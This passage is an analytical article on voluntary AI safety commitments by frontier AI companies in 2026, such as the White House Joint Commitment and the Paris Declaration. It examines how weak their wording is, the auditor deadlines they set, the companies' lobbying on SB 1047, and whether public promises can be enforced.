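| Date | 29 September | 9 November | Early December |
| Companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and six smaller companies | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and others |
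| What outsiders can check | Whether a company has hired an auditor | Whether outsiders test its models | Almost nothing |
| Known follow-up | Deadlines in December and January | None | None |

The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, has four parts. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists them as internal controls on what models can do, a team that checks whether those controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees all of this. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it has no enforcement mechanism.

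The wording is even weaker, because the companies wrote that they "believe" each company "should" put the four layers in place. Connor Martin, who used to negotiate security agreements with companies for the US Treasury, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations article that any government lawyer would strike out both words, because nobody could show that a company had broken such a promise. The companies used "will" only when they agreed to meet regularly.

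Many readers will have come away with a stronger impression. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reported that companies "must" build robust processes and that the document "mandates" the four layers. If companies sign partly to influence what the public believes, coverage like this is a large part of the benefit.

Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, is more favourable, calling the commitment in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation. The follow-up gives that view some support. On 3 December the signatories met the administration's AI task force and agreed on dates, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*:

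| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal safety team, hired an external auditor, and announced a plan for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards in place for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

This is an improvement, because a company either has an auditor on 31 December or it doesn't. The last item is softer, because the companies only "will aim" to hold the board meeting, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing, and LaCasse notes in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses a deadline.

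Hiring an auditor could also mean very little. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the signatories didn't define who is qualified to audit or what counts as independent. A company could hire the firm that designed its controls, or keep the biggest risks out of the audit. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the text does lack these definitions.

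The deadline will be a better test of xAI than of Anthropic, which already had outside evaluators when it signed.

The Paris Call has a different group of signatories. Google, Meta and xAI did not sign, and neither did the American and Chinese governments, although the US Treasury secretary joined the discussions. The companies that signed promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing but set no shared limits on risk, and Stanciuc reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak. Outsiders can check whether an independent group has tested a model, but they would need access to the company's systems to check whether a shutdown mechanism works.

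Much of Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also sets out shared goals rather than duties. Its signatories agree, for example, that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. That is probably true, but it doesn't oblige any company to act.

The Dumfries House Principles are vaguer. They came out of a meeting that King Charles held in Scotland, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit, drafted them. Developers agreed to make models "safe, honest and transparent by design", keep humans in control and protect the environment. LaCasse could not establish whether the ten principles are binding in any sense. It is hard to imagine that signing them would burden any developer, careful or careless.

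### Do signatories support laws that would hold them to their promises?

The companies' record is mixed. The clearest case is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year and to be able to shut their models down. Both were among the main voluntary promises that companies made in autumn 2026.

OpenAI opposed the bill in August 2024, three months after signing the Seoul commitments, arguing that the federal government should set the rules. Google and Meta, which had also signed in Seoul, objected too. After the bill was amended, Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said California should probably pass it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, exactly two years before the companies signed the Joint Commitment.

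A company can oppose a bill without breaking a promise, since it may sincerely want audits but dislike a particular state's version of them. Positions on the bill were also a poor guide to safety practice. xAI's owner supported it, but xAI now scores far below OpenAI, which didn't support it. Still, companies that resist a legal duty and later volunteer for something similar seem to value being able to stop doing it.

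OpenAI has since proposed a federal law of its own. *A blueprint for a federal framework*, which the company published in June 2026, lists the industry's voluntary commitments to the White House among the "building blocks" already in place. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that the proposal came out a day after an executive order on AI and in the same week that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met congressional leaders. Two members of Congress had also just drafted a bipartisan bill.

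OpenAI is using voluntary commitments to argue for a federal law, not to prevent one. But a federal law can replace stricter state laws, and Congress has already tried to override state rules on AI. Whether a company wants a federal law therefore matters less than whether that law would be tougher than California's. Democrats will control the next Congress, so signatories may soon have to take a position on bills that would make audits compulsory. Much of their lobbying will be private, so outsiders won't be able to compare it with their pledges.

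### What is a public promise good for?

Even a company that signs only for show gives its critics a public promise to quote. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, journalists could point out that the company had promised to publish one. Wang and colleagues could turn the White House commitments into 30 indicators because companies had put their promises in writing. An employee who thinks the company is rushing a launch is also in a stronger position if the chief executive has publicly promised to test first.

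Such criticism is a penalty in Han and colleagues' model, and they suggest damaging a cheat's public reputation as one way to enforce an agreement. Criticism alone is unlikely to be a large enough penalty. Martin argues that companies will put more money and computing power into safety only when failures cost them more than slowing down would. Anthropic lost $8 billion in 2025 while its revenue grew more than tenfold, and falling behind at that rate of growth would cost far more than some critical news coverage.

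Courts could impose a bigger penalty, since a company that misleads the public about its safety practices may be breaking consumer protection law. So far this is mostly a possibility. The class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in is based on a California computer access law, not a voluntary code, and California's own lawsuit isn't based on a voluntary code either. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive claims by companies.

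Voluntary codes may do more by making later laws easier to write. In Seoul in 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and California made this compulsory for the largest developers from 2026. Lawmakers could see from the published frameworks that the requirement was workable, though they might have written it without the Seoul commitments. The signatories of the Joint Commitment accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn their four layers into law too.

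All of these uses depend on precise wording, because nobody can hold a company to a belief about what companies should do. Outsiders can check a specific commitment; on 1 January 2027, for example, any journalist can ask six companies for the name of their auditor.
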